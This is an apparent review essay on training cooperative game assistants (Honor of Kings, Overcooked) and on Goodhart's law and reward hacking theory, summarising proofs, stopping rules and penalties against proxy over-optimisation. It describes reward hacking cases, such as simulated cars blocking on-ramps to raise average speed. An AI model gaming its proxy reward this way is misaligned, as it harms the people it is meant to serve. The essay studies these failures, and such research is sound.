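The players clearly preferred the RLHG assistant. Overall preference rose by 1.13 points among high-level players and 1.30 among general-level players, with margins of error of at most ±0.35. On the questions about gaming experience and overall preference, a 3 meant "close to teaming up with human teammates", so players rated the assistant above what they remembered of playing with people. The margins were calculated as if each match were independent, but each person rated 20 matches, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It would have to be several times larger to erase the gap.

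The assistant seems to have helped non-experts too, even though it was trained with an expert-level simulated player. General-level players gained 1.66 points of MVP score, slightly more than high-level players, who gained 1.42.

The drop in the win rate is less certain. The percentages are consistent with an even split of 150 matches per agent in each group, which would mean that wins fell from 78 to 70 for the high-level players and from 51 to 45 for the others. For both groups combined, a rough calculation puts the true change between about 12 percentage points worse and 3 points better. The far more numerous simulated matches also showed a small drop, so the loss is probably real.

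General-level players with the RLHG assistant had better personal statistics than high-level players with Wukong on all four goals. But they won only 30% of their matches, compared with 52% for the high-level players.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lost wins. The overall ratings support this conclusion, even though the players had been told to win as often as they could. The players also received \$5 for each match and another \$2 for a win, but a drop of five percentage points in the win rate costs a player only about ten cents a match, so the payment hardly tests how much winning matters to them.

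The four personal statistics are weaker evidence of a better experience than they may appear. Gao and colleagues call these results objective, and a program did count them, but they measure the goals the assistant had trained to improve. Their rise confirms that the training carried over from a simulated player to people, but not that the goals were well chosen. The people asked were the same 30 who had voted for those goals, which makes agreement more likely.

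Before the matches, the players also read that their agent teammates would help them achieve their personal goals, and one screen explained which goals these were. Wukong did not try to help with them. The players didn't know which agent they had, but they could easily notice whether their teammates ignored them. Players who had been promised help and didn't get it had good reason to give a low rating.

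Participants might have preferred the agents trained on human gain partly because those agents paid more attention to them. One participant complained that the Wukong agents "rarely paid attention to my gameplay behavior", and another felt isolated. Any teammate that stayed nearby and left some monsters alone might have received better ratings than Wukong, even without the two stages of training on human gain. A fairer baseline would have been a Wukong agent with a few hand-written rules for keeping the player company.

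HRE would have been another useful comparison, since it differed from RLHG only in how it handled the player's reward. Leaving it out spared the participants many defeats, but as a result nobody asked them whether they would mind a teammate that followed them for the whole match.

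## How optimising a proxy can lower true value

A proxy that tracks a player's enjoyment in ordinary matches can stop tracking it once training pushes the proxy's score up. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most proxy reward, and that behaviour may be rare in the ordinary play where the proxy and true rewards agreed.

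Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the effect as a drop in true return. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that results from training on the proxy with optimisation pressure $\lambda$, which runs from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the best possible policy for the proxy). If $J$ is the true return, the drop is

$$\max_\lambda J(\pi_\lambda) - J(\pi_1)$$

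A positive drop means that training went on too long, but the player may still have gained overall. If the true return climbs from 2 to 5 and then slips to 4, the drop is 1, but the player is still 2 better off than at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter test, calling it reward hacking only when the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy the designer started from.

In a few tasks the proxy and the goal coincide. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, since a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. It contrasts this with a program that passes every supplied test but has a bug on an input nobody tested. A table of kills and assists is more like the tests, because it samples a few signs of a good match.

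### Dividing effort among three goals

Suppose a player values three things an assistant can do: setting up kills, collecting resources and protecting a friend. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The assistant divides its effort into shares $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ that add up to 1, and the benefit of each is logarithmic, so the first bit of effort counts most:

$$u = 0.5 \ln f_1 + 0.3 \ln f_2 + 0.2 \ln f_3$$

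At the best split, moving a little effort from one goal to another makes no difference. This happens when each weight divided by its share gives the same number, so the best shares equal the weights. An assistant that maximises a proxy with weights $\hat c_j$ instead of the true weights $c_j$ will therefore use $\hat c_j$ as its shares. Compared with the best split, the player loses

$$L = \sum_j c_j \ln \frac{c_j}{\hat c_j}$$

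With proxy weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are −0.091, 0 and 0.139, so the loss is about 0.05. This is small, the same amount the player would lose if the assistant had the right weights but 4.6% less effort to give.

This example also contains a Goodhart drop. If the assistant starts with an equal split and moves in a straight line towards the split that scores highest on the proxy, the player's value rises from −1.099 to −1.030 about 60% of the way along, then falls to −1.077 at the end. The assistant goes too far, but the player still does better than with the equal split.

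Suppose the designer forgets about protection. The assistant then gives it no effort, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the player's loss is infinite. The loss grows slowly as the effort on protection approaches zero. If the other two goals keep their correct ratio, the player loses 0.43 when protection gets 1% of the effort and 0.88 when it gets 0.1%.

The loss is unlimited because the logarithm makes every goal indispensable, so no number of kills can make up for a complete lack of protection. With square roots in place of logarithms, the best split is worth 0.616, and an assistant that forgets protection still delivers 0.583, which is about 5% less than the best split and slightly more than the 0.577 from an equal split. How much an omission lowers true value therefore depends on whether the player can do without the missing goal, and a designer who forgot that goal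 won't have asked the player about it.

The player's own effort also changes the result. Suppose the player contributes a tenth as much effort as the assistant and spends all of it on protecting the friend. Even with logarithms, the loss is then only about 0.055 compared with the best joint split. But the player can reduce the loss this way only if they can do the job the assistant leaves undone. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, a player often couldn't, because neither cook can serve a soup alone.

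### Leaving something out of the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omissions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and every attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

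If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their main theorem shows that optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if the minimum value of some omitted attribute is low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

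A two-feature example from Neth shows that when features have a floor, optimising a proxy can raise or lower true utility, depending on where the player starts. In game terms, let $x$ be help with kills and $y$ be protection, neither of which can go below zero. The player's utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising the proxy leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. A player who started with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, while one who started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't by itself explain when a proxy does harm. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can do damage with those functions too.

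Losses in a match are limited, because a bad assistant can spoil only 10 or 20 minutes and the player can leave sooner, so the conclusion about unlimited losses doesn't carry over. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the person can change the world only through the robot, whereas a player controls a character. But the swap argument still applies, because an assistant's time is limited.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also add an off switch to the model, which resembles a player's ability to quit. If the robot might give up a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest choice with the switch alone is to turn the robot off immediately and gain nothing. Their model guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly, and receives regular updates naming the attributes the person currently cares about most, but a player who can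 only quit can't give those updates.

Listing every attribute the person values wouldn't remove the danger either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that reward all of these attributes but trade them off differently than the person would. Any outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse maximises one of these proxies, however little the person likes that outcome. In their restaurant example, an agent rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely. Adding "protection" to the Honor of Kings table with too low a weight could likewise produce an assistant that never protects anyone.

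That is a worst case, and Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. Another of their theorems shows that a proxy can be within a small tolerance of the true value almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. The proof takes the true value function and adds a thin spike at the worst possible state. A designer choosing nine weights for game events is unlikely to create that spike by accident. A neural network that learned its reward from examples might have such spikes, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often.

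### Comparing all possible policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect proxy could be completely safe. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy would raise the return on one reward and lower it on the other. They prove that when the agent can use any policy that chooses actions based only on the current situation, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all such policies identically. This result excludes trivial rewards, which give every such policy the same return.

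One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counted for less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and the return grows as the policy moves in that direction. If the proxy and true rewards point in different directions and every policy is available, some change in policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

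This applies to a cooperative game if the player can be treated as part of the environment, which is possible when the player's reactions depend only on the current situation, including what they remember of the match. In that case, no event-based reward is completely safe unless it ranks every policy exactly as the player would.

But the theorem doesn't show how much the player would lose, or whether training would ever make the harmful switch. The effort-splitting proxy with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is hackable, yet maximising it still beats an equal split. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as particularly strict. It proves that its own repaired proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. This guarantee is much weaker, but closer to what a designer wants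 to know, which is whether the trained assistant is worse than the old one.

### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to explain why the true return often rises before it falls. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in a direction that still increases the proxy but may lower the true return.

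In a simplified example, the proxy gives an assistant one point for rescuing a friend and one for setting up a kill, but the player cares only about rescues. The assistant has three minutes, and a rescue takes two minutes while setting up a kill takes one. The assistant starts out idle, and training increases both activities equally until one rescue and one kill fill the time, for a proxy score of 2. The assistant can then score higher only by replacing the rescue with two more kills, which raises the score to 3 but reduces the number of rescues from 1 back to 0.

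Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer first sets an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below

$$\lVert R \rVert \sin\theta$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction. In the rescue example, the true angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of change before the turn and 0.45 after it, so the rule stops training with the rescue intact. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37, and training would continue until the rescue was gone.

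The team tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids and randomly generated worlds. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn reward. The true return dropped in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, training all the way did no harm compared with stopping earlier. This suggests that maximising an imperfect proxy is often fine, although random blends may not resemble the mistakes people make when they write rewards by hand.

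The stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is pessimistic by design, since it stops as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even if most would still rise.

For an assistant, the hard part is finding $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with a trustworthy but hard-to-obtain judgement of the true reward, such as an expert's. The only expert on a player's enjoyment is the player, who can rate a few matches but not the millions used in training. Early improvement is also less certain for an assistant that begins as a skilled agent, because its settled habits put it close to the faces of the shape. The true reward could therefore start to fall almost immediately. The shape also changes if the player changes style in response to the assistant.

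Designers can still use a cruder limit. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they settled on a moderate weight for the player's reward. A designer could also leave one measure, such as how often players finish their matches, out of the reward and stop training when that measure starts to fall.

### Staying near a reference policy

Another remedy is to let training continue but penalise the assistant for straying from familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues developed a version of this for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. In their traffic simulator, a few automated cars trained without the penalty to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so speed could correlate with short commutes in human driving even though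 the correlation fails when ramps are blocked.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and let $g$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

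Chi-squared ($\chi^2$) measures how far the new policy differs from the reference policy in the situations it visits and the actions it takes there. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does.

Suppose the original agent spends 1% of a match beside the player, a new assistant spends 10%, and nothing else changes. Then $\chi^2$ is about 0.8. If $r$ is 0.8, the theorem guarantees a true improvement once the proxy gain exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. If the assistant spends half the match beside the player, $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 2.95 standard deviations. A smaller gain may still leave the player better off, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

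Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of the two policies' actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty can miss small changes that add up. In a simulated diabetes task where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Similarly, an assistant that turns towards the player slightly more often at each step could end up following them for the whole match.

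The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
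| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the $\chi^2$ penalty, training on the same flawed proxies that had caused severe damage improved on the reference policy in all three tasks. In traffic and glucose control, the results came close to those from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political downsides of decisions, the penalty avoided the damage but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. These results are for the best penalty strength tried. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose a strength without knowing how each one affects it.

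The traffic task is fairly close to a cooperative game, because the automated cars share the road with simulated human drivers. But choosing a reference policy for an assistant is a problem, because the natural choice is the original agent, which mostly ignored the player in Honor of Kings. Keeping the assistant close to that agent would limit the harm it does, but also much of the help it gives. Records of good human teammates might make a better reference, if the designer can turn them into a policy.

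The theorem also requires the new policy to avoid any situation that the reference policy never reaches. A player who responds to help by trying something new could break this condition, even if the assistant behaves conservatively. Calculating $r$ also requires knowing what the player values from moment to moment.

### Very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens as an agent's abilities grow while its proxy stays fixed. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, however the agent brings them about. Under their assumptions, a proxy must contain at least a certain number of bits of information about the true reward if a very capable agent is to maximise it safely:

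$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{D}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. The term $D$ compares a chosen safety threshold with the value of pursuing a goal unrelated to the true one. It is large when unrelated goals almost always lead to bad outcomes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, pursuing an unrelated goal is worth about 0.01, and $p$ is one in a million. Then $D$ is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real proxies to need far more. They suggest that for a coding agent in a large company, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

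The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that a player enjoyed one match would reveal nothing about an almost identical match. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the requirement would probably still be huge. For games, a more important assumption is that there is a large gap between an agent that acts at random, which is useless but harmless, and one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Their definition of catastrophe relies on this gap, but in a battle game, a teammate that presses random buttons already ruins the match. If the gap is small, $D$ is small too, and the theorem requires almost nothing of the proxy.

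*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that errors in approximation, estimation and optimisation prevent trained models from fully satisfying their objective. These errors would affect an assistant even if its reward were perfect. They weaken any prediction that depends on complete optimisation, including the theorem on omitted attributes. A flawed proxy can still be unsafe, because an assistant can do damage long before it maximises the proxy.

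Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than the best policy chosen without any information. Moderate optimisation can therefore be useful in the same model where full optimisation can be catastrophic. This result too shows only that a suitable proxy and amount exist, and the designer still has to find them.

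In a cooperative game, the player can help limit how far the assistant pursues the proxy. Someone who dislikes the assistant's help can refuse the kills it sets up, move away or leave the match, all of which reduce the proxy reward. But the assistant learns from these reactions only if its training partner reacts the same way. If a simulated player accepts every kill and always stays to the end, training does not discourage unwanted help.

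## Training with simulated players who want different things

Simulated players usually pursue whatever the game rewards. An assistant trained with them can be very good at the game and still get in the way of a person who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato that makes this failure easy to see.

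Players there can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, and a mixed soup earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup earns points faster.

Yu and colleagues tried an existing method, fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains several self-play agents, saves earlier versions of each to represent weaker players, and then trains an assistant with all of them. Every agent learned to cook only onion soup, so the assistant never trained with one that used tomatoes. When a player started a tomato soup, the assistant added onions and ruined it. A person might prefer tomatoes because they are tired of onions, which the score does not account for.

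### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

Their own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each simulated player a reward that its teammate can't see. The hidden reward is event-based, like the one for Honor of Kings, but its weights come from random draws instead of a survey. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20, and putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. The game's own score has a weight of 0 or 1, so about half of the draws leave it out. About half also include a bonus of 10 for spoiling a soup. The eleven weights allow roughly 35,000 combinations, and the program draws 36.

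For each draw, the program trains a simulated player to maximise the hidden reward, alongside a teammate that maximises the game score. The two learn together, ideally until neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so the program then removes near-duplicates. It measures how far apart two simulated players are by counting events in their games:

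$$d_{ij} = \sum_k c_k \,\lvert n_k^i - n_k^j \rvert$$

Here $n_k^i$ is how often event $k$ happens in an average game with player $i$, and $c_k$ keeps common events from outweighing rare ones. The program starts with a random player and keeps adding the one that increases the total distance most, until it has 18. This removes players who differ only in the route they take to the same tomatoes. It could also remove a player who differs only in manner, for example by stepping aside in a narrow corridor.

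Another 18 partners come from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which trains agents on the game score with a bonus for variety. The assistant then trains for 100 million time steps with partners picked at random from all 36. Its network has memory, so it can adjust to a partner based on their earlier moves.

Yu and colleagues credit the filter with much of the result, but their tests leave some doubt. With cloned players in Counter Circuit, the full method scored about 107. Training with all 36 unfiltered players gave a score of about 97, and adding the 18 MEP agents to those 36 lowered it to about 84. If duplicates were the only problem, adding MEP agents should not have lowered the score.

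### Accommodating a preference without valuing it

The preferences belong to the simulated players. The assistant's own objective is still the average game score across the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{36}\sum_{k=1}^{36} J_{\text{task}}(\pi, \pi_k)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi_k$ is a simulated player's policy, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected task return when they play together. The hidden weights affect this sum only by changing how each simulated player moves. The objective Gao and colleagues used for Honor of Kings has a separate term, $V_H$, for the player's own reward.

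The difference hardly shows in Distant Tomato, because finishing a tomato lover's soup earns 20 points and spoiling it earns none. It would show with someone who likes to cover the counters with onions. Yu and colleagues tested a scripted player that does this in Counter Circuit. The HSP assistant scored 107.5 with it, compared with 63.7 to 88.9 for the other methods. But an assistant can earn points with such a partner by turning the onions into soup, which clears the counters the player was trying to fill.

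Similarly, an assistant trained this way in Honor of Kings could learn to win alongside someone who always protects a friend. The assistant would protect that friend only when doing so helped win the match.

In Distant Tomato, Yu and colleagues trained the assistant on the game score plus bonuses meant to speed up learning, a common practice called reward shaping. At the start of training, the assistant could earn 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes, and 5 for putting a tomato where it fitted the soup. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. Shaping bonuses faded to zero in the other kitchens, but here they never fell below half their starting value. The HSP assistant may therefore have joined in with tomato soups partly because the bonuses directly rewarded it for doing so. The other methods seem to have used the same bonuses, but their assistants trained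 with onion cooks and would rarely have seen a pot of tomatoes.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Yu and colleagues justify hidden rewards with a lemma: for any player policy that depends only on the current situation, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither the player nor the assistant could do better on their own reward by changing policy alone.

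To prove it, they choose the assistant policy that scores highest with the given player, then treat that assistant as part of the kitchen. They still need a reward under which the player's policy is the best response. Their proof adds a small bonus for varied choices, so the best policy favours better actions without always choosing the same one. For any two actions $a$ and $a'$ in situation $s$, it satisfies

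$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where $Q$ is the player's expected return after an action, including the bonus for variety later on, and $\tau$ is the strength of that bonus. If a player reaches for a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20% of the time, and $\tau$ is 1, the tomato must be worth 1.39 more.

The player's behaviour fixes only these differences. In the proof, the most likely action in each situation can have any reward, and the rewards for the other actions follow from it, so many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Without the bonus for variety, even a reward of zero for everything would be consistent with the player's behaviour, since a player with nothing to gain has no reason to change.

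Two players can behave identically but want different things, and the difference matters as soon as an assistant changes their situation. Suppose both walk across the kitchen for tomatoes, but one enjoys the walk while the other only wants the tomatoes in the pot. An assistant that moves the tomatoes closer pleases the second player and spoils the game for the first. Because their earlier behaviour was the same, the assistant couldn't tell which player it was helping, even with a perfect model of how they play.

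HSP doesn't need to settle it, because it uses hidden rewards only to generate varied behaviour. Yu and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable mix of hidden rewards, the assistant's average score with people can get arbitrarily close to the best possible. But they build that mix from the true distribution of people's policies, which nobody knows, and they measure success by the game score. Neither result covers people who change how they play between games.

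### Scripted players and real ones

The table shows how four assistants did in Distant Tomato. TrajDiv is another method that trains with a varied set of agents, all rewarded by the game score. The scores with people are averages over the two starting positions.

| | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a script that only adds tomatoes to pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
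| Score with a script that also delivers soup | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Score with people trying to score highly | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Wrong additions to a pot containing tomatoes | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes correctly added to such a pot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

With the script that only adds tomatoes, the HSP assistant and its partner delivered about 14 soups per game, while the other pairs delivered about one. None of the assistants had trained with the scripts. But the choice of weights helped HSP somewhat. Picking up a tomato could never have a negative weight, while picking up an onion could, so the randomly drawn players tended to prefer tomatoes.

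To test the assistants with people, Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, over 90% of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with all four assistants, with no time limit, and ranked them by how much they helped. They then played 24 games in which they tried to get the highest score they could. The assistants paused for seven steps before each move, because people in earlier trials had disliked partners that moved so fast they left the person little to do.

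Volunteers ranked HSP most helpful in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, Coordination Ring, they preferred MEP, although Yu and colleagues observed that only the HSP assistant made way for a player there. When volunteers played for points, HSP scored highest in Counter Circuit and in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots. In Many Orders, it picked up an average of 5.64 soups from the middle pot, compared with about 2 or fewer for the other assistants.

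In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average score of the assistants when playing with people. The gap is small compared with the variation between games, so it could be chance. Players aiming for points also had good reason to cook onion soup, which would have given HSP little chance to use what it had learned about tomatoes. Yet Yu and colleagues report on their project page that almost all participants considered HSP the best partner in that kitchen.

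### Errors in the simulated player

The older approach is to train with a single model of a person. Carroll and colleagues tested it with 60 people recruited online, who each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. An assistant trained with a cloned player scored significantly higher overall than agents trained by self-play or with a population of other agents.

The self-play agents failed because they acted as if their partners would play the way they did. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited for the player to deliver the soup from it, while the player was filling the other pot. In Coordination Ring, they would only go around in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

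The difference between agents was smaller with people than with the clone used as a simulated test player. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned an agent's habits and worked around them, which the clone couldn't do. If so, tests with clones exaggerate how badly self-play agents do with people. An assistant trained with clones also can't learn to make use of a player who adapts. In one starting position, training went badly and the assistant left most of the hard work to the clone.

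Yu and colleagues compared what share of the onions and deliveries each player handled in a game. People ranged from doing little of a job to doing most of it, and the clones covered only a narrow part of that range. This helps explain why HSP had little or no advantage in tests with clones. In Coordination Ring, HSP scored about 160 with a clone, slightly less than MEP.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to widen the range of simulated players by training a network on records of play. One part of the network compresses a game into a short list of numbers that represents the player's style, and another uses the list to predict the player's actions. Changing the numbers produces new simulated players, including blends of styles in the records. Assistants trained with these players scored better with real people than assistants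 trained with the original agents or clones. The paper's map of styles appears to show much wider coverage, but it is weaker evidence than the scores because it uses the network's own measure of style.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds simulated players whose limits on perception and movement come from research on human physiology. They play somewhat like real people but differ less from one another than people do. The planned test with people has not yet been done.

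A simulated player can also fail to show the preference its designer intended. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different styles of play, then turned each description into a simulated player in two ways. The language model wrote either a program to control the player directly or a reward function for training one. The same model then judged from the games whether the player showed the intended style. In Overcooked, it found the intended style in 63% of games with the programmed players but only 41% with the trained ones. A reward written to produce a preference is itself a proxy, and the simulated player can earn it without behaving as intended.

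In experiments by Teiletche and colleagues, every assistant trained with only one or two distinct partners scored about zero with at least one unfamiliar scripted player. The worst scores improved sharply when training included three or more partners. They tested only with simulated players and say that a study with people is still necessary.

Researchers now also test assistants with simulated players that have preferences. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses them because earlier work found that their variety is closer to that of human teams. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives each test player at most three preferences, so that its tendencies are easy to interpret. If an assistant trained on the same list of events, such a test would provide little evidence of how it handles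 preferences missing from the list.

### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle many kitchens, because habits that suit only one layout would no longer work. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this with automatically generated kitchens in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their self-play agents cooperated with unfamiliar agents and people in kitchens they had never seen. Self-play's earlier failures therefore came at least partly from training in too few settings.

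Training an agent in many locations doesn't fully remove its private habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners and new goal locations, an agent trained by self-play across many locations scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

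Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by adding a training task in which the assistant's network also predicts the game's next state, which it can do well only by predicting the partner's move. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens, saved versions from different stages of training, and used them all as partners for the assistant.

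Seventy-three people then played with this assistant and five others in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It had the highest average score, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained specifically for them. People also rated it the most adaptable and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training with varied, imperfect partners. When real people played, there were fewer collisions and cooperation was smoother.

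Zhang and colleagues' training partners were no more varied than those of rival methods, by one measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. They averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Training in many kitchens and predicting the next step probably account for much of the advantage over those methods.

All these partners also tried to raise the same shared score, so they differed in skill and habits but not in what they wanted. The assistant's network detected differences in skill, and its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported. With a less trained partner, the assistant was more likely to put its onion where it would complete at least one soup. An assistant that has only seen low-scoring moves from unskilled partners might treat someone who prefers a slower soup as a beginner. The kitchens in the human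 test offered only onion soup, so the results can't show whether this happens.

### Helping with a wrong estimate of the partner's reward

Unlike HSP, some assistants try to increase the partner's own reward, and they need an estimate of it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens when that estimate is poor. In their model, the total reward of one chef in a pair is

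$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda r_2$$

where $r_1$ is what this chef enjoys, $r_2$ is what the other chef enjoys, and $\lambda$ is the chef's altruism. A selfish chef has a $\lambda$ of zero, and a spiteful one has a negative $\lambda$.

The researchers simulated three chefs who worked in pairs in a small kitchen. One enjoyed cooking, another enjoyed delivering, and the third enjoyed both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. A program used 1,000 recorded games to estimate what each chef enjoyed. The researchers then replaced one chef with an agent that maximised the estimated $r_1 + \lambda r_2$ and raised $\lambda$ to make the agent more altruistic.

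With estimates from an existing method called MAMQL, increasing the agent's intended altruism did not raise the partner's true reward and sometimes lowered it. The method had data from only one pair of chefs and separated enjoyment from spite poorly. If a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague, the method might infer that the chef enjoys standing there. Raising $\lambda$ then makes the agent work harder for something its partner doesn't want. The weight $\alpha$ on the player's reward in Honor of Kings carries the same risk if the reward table is wrong.

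Villin and Dimitrakakis's method used the same number of games, but divided them among all three possible pairs. Raising $\lambda$ benefited the partner almost as much as it did with an agent that knew the true rewards. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in the estimated rewards was 0.016, compared with 0.330 for MAMQL. When their method used games from only one pair, its error was 0.225, so most of the improvement came from observing the chefs with different colleagues.

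Observing a chef with different colleagues helps because a chef who enjoys being at the pot will tend to go there with anyone, while a spiteful one has more reason to block a colleague who needs the pot. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching each chef in two sufficiently different groups reveals their altruism exactly and their enjoyment up to a constant. This removes most of the freedom that the HSP lemma leaves, but it requires strong assumptions, namely that the chefs respond to one another almost optimally, that they know what the others enjoy, and that each is equally altruistic towards all the others.

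The study involved no people. It also assumed that a player is equally altruistic toward all teammates, which would be wrong for the Honor of Kings player who wants to protect one particular friend. A single estimate of $\lambda$ would probably be too low for that friend and too high for the other teammates.

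## Rewarding the assistant for widening the player's options

If an assistant is wrong about what the player enjoys, trying harder to help can make things worse. Some researchers therefore leave the player's goals out of the reward and train the assistant to give the player more options, since a player with more options is more likely to have the one they want.

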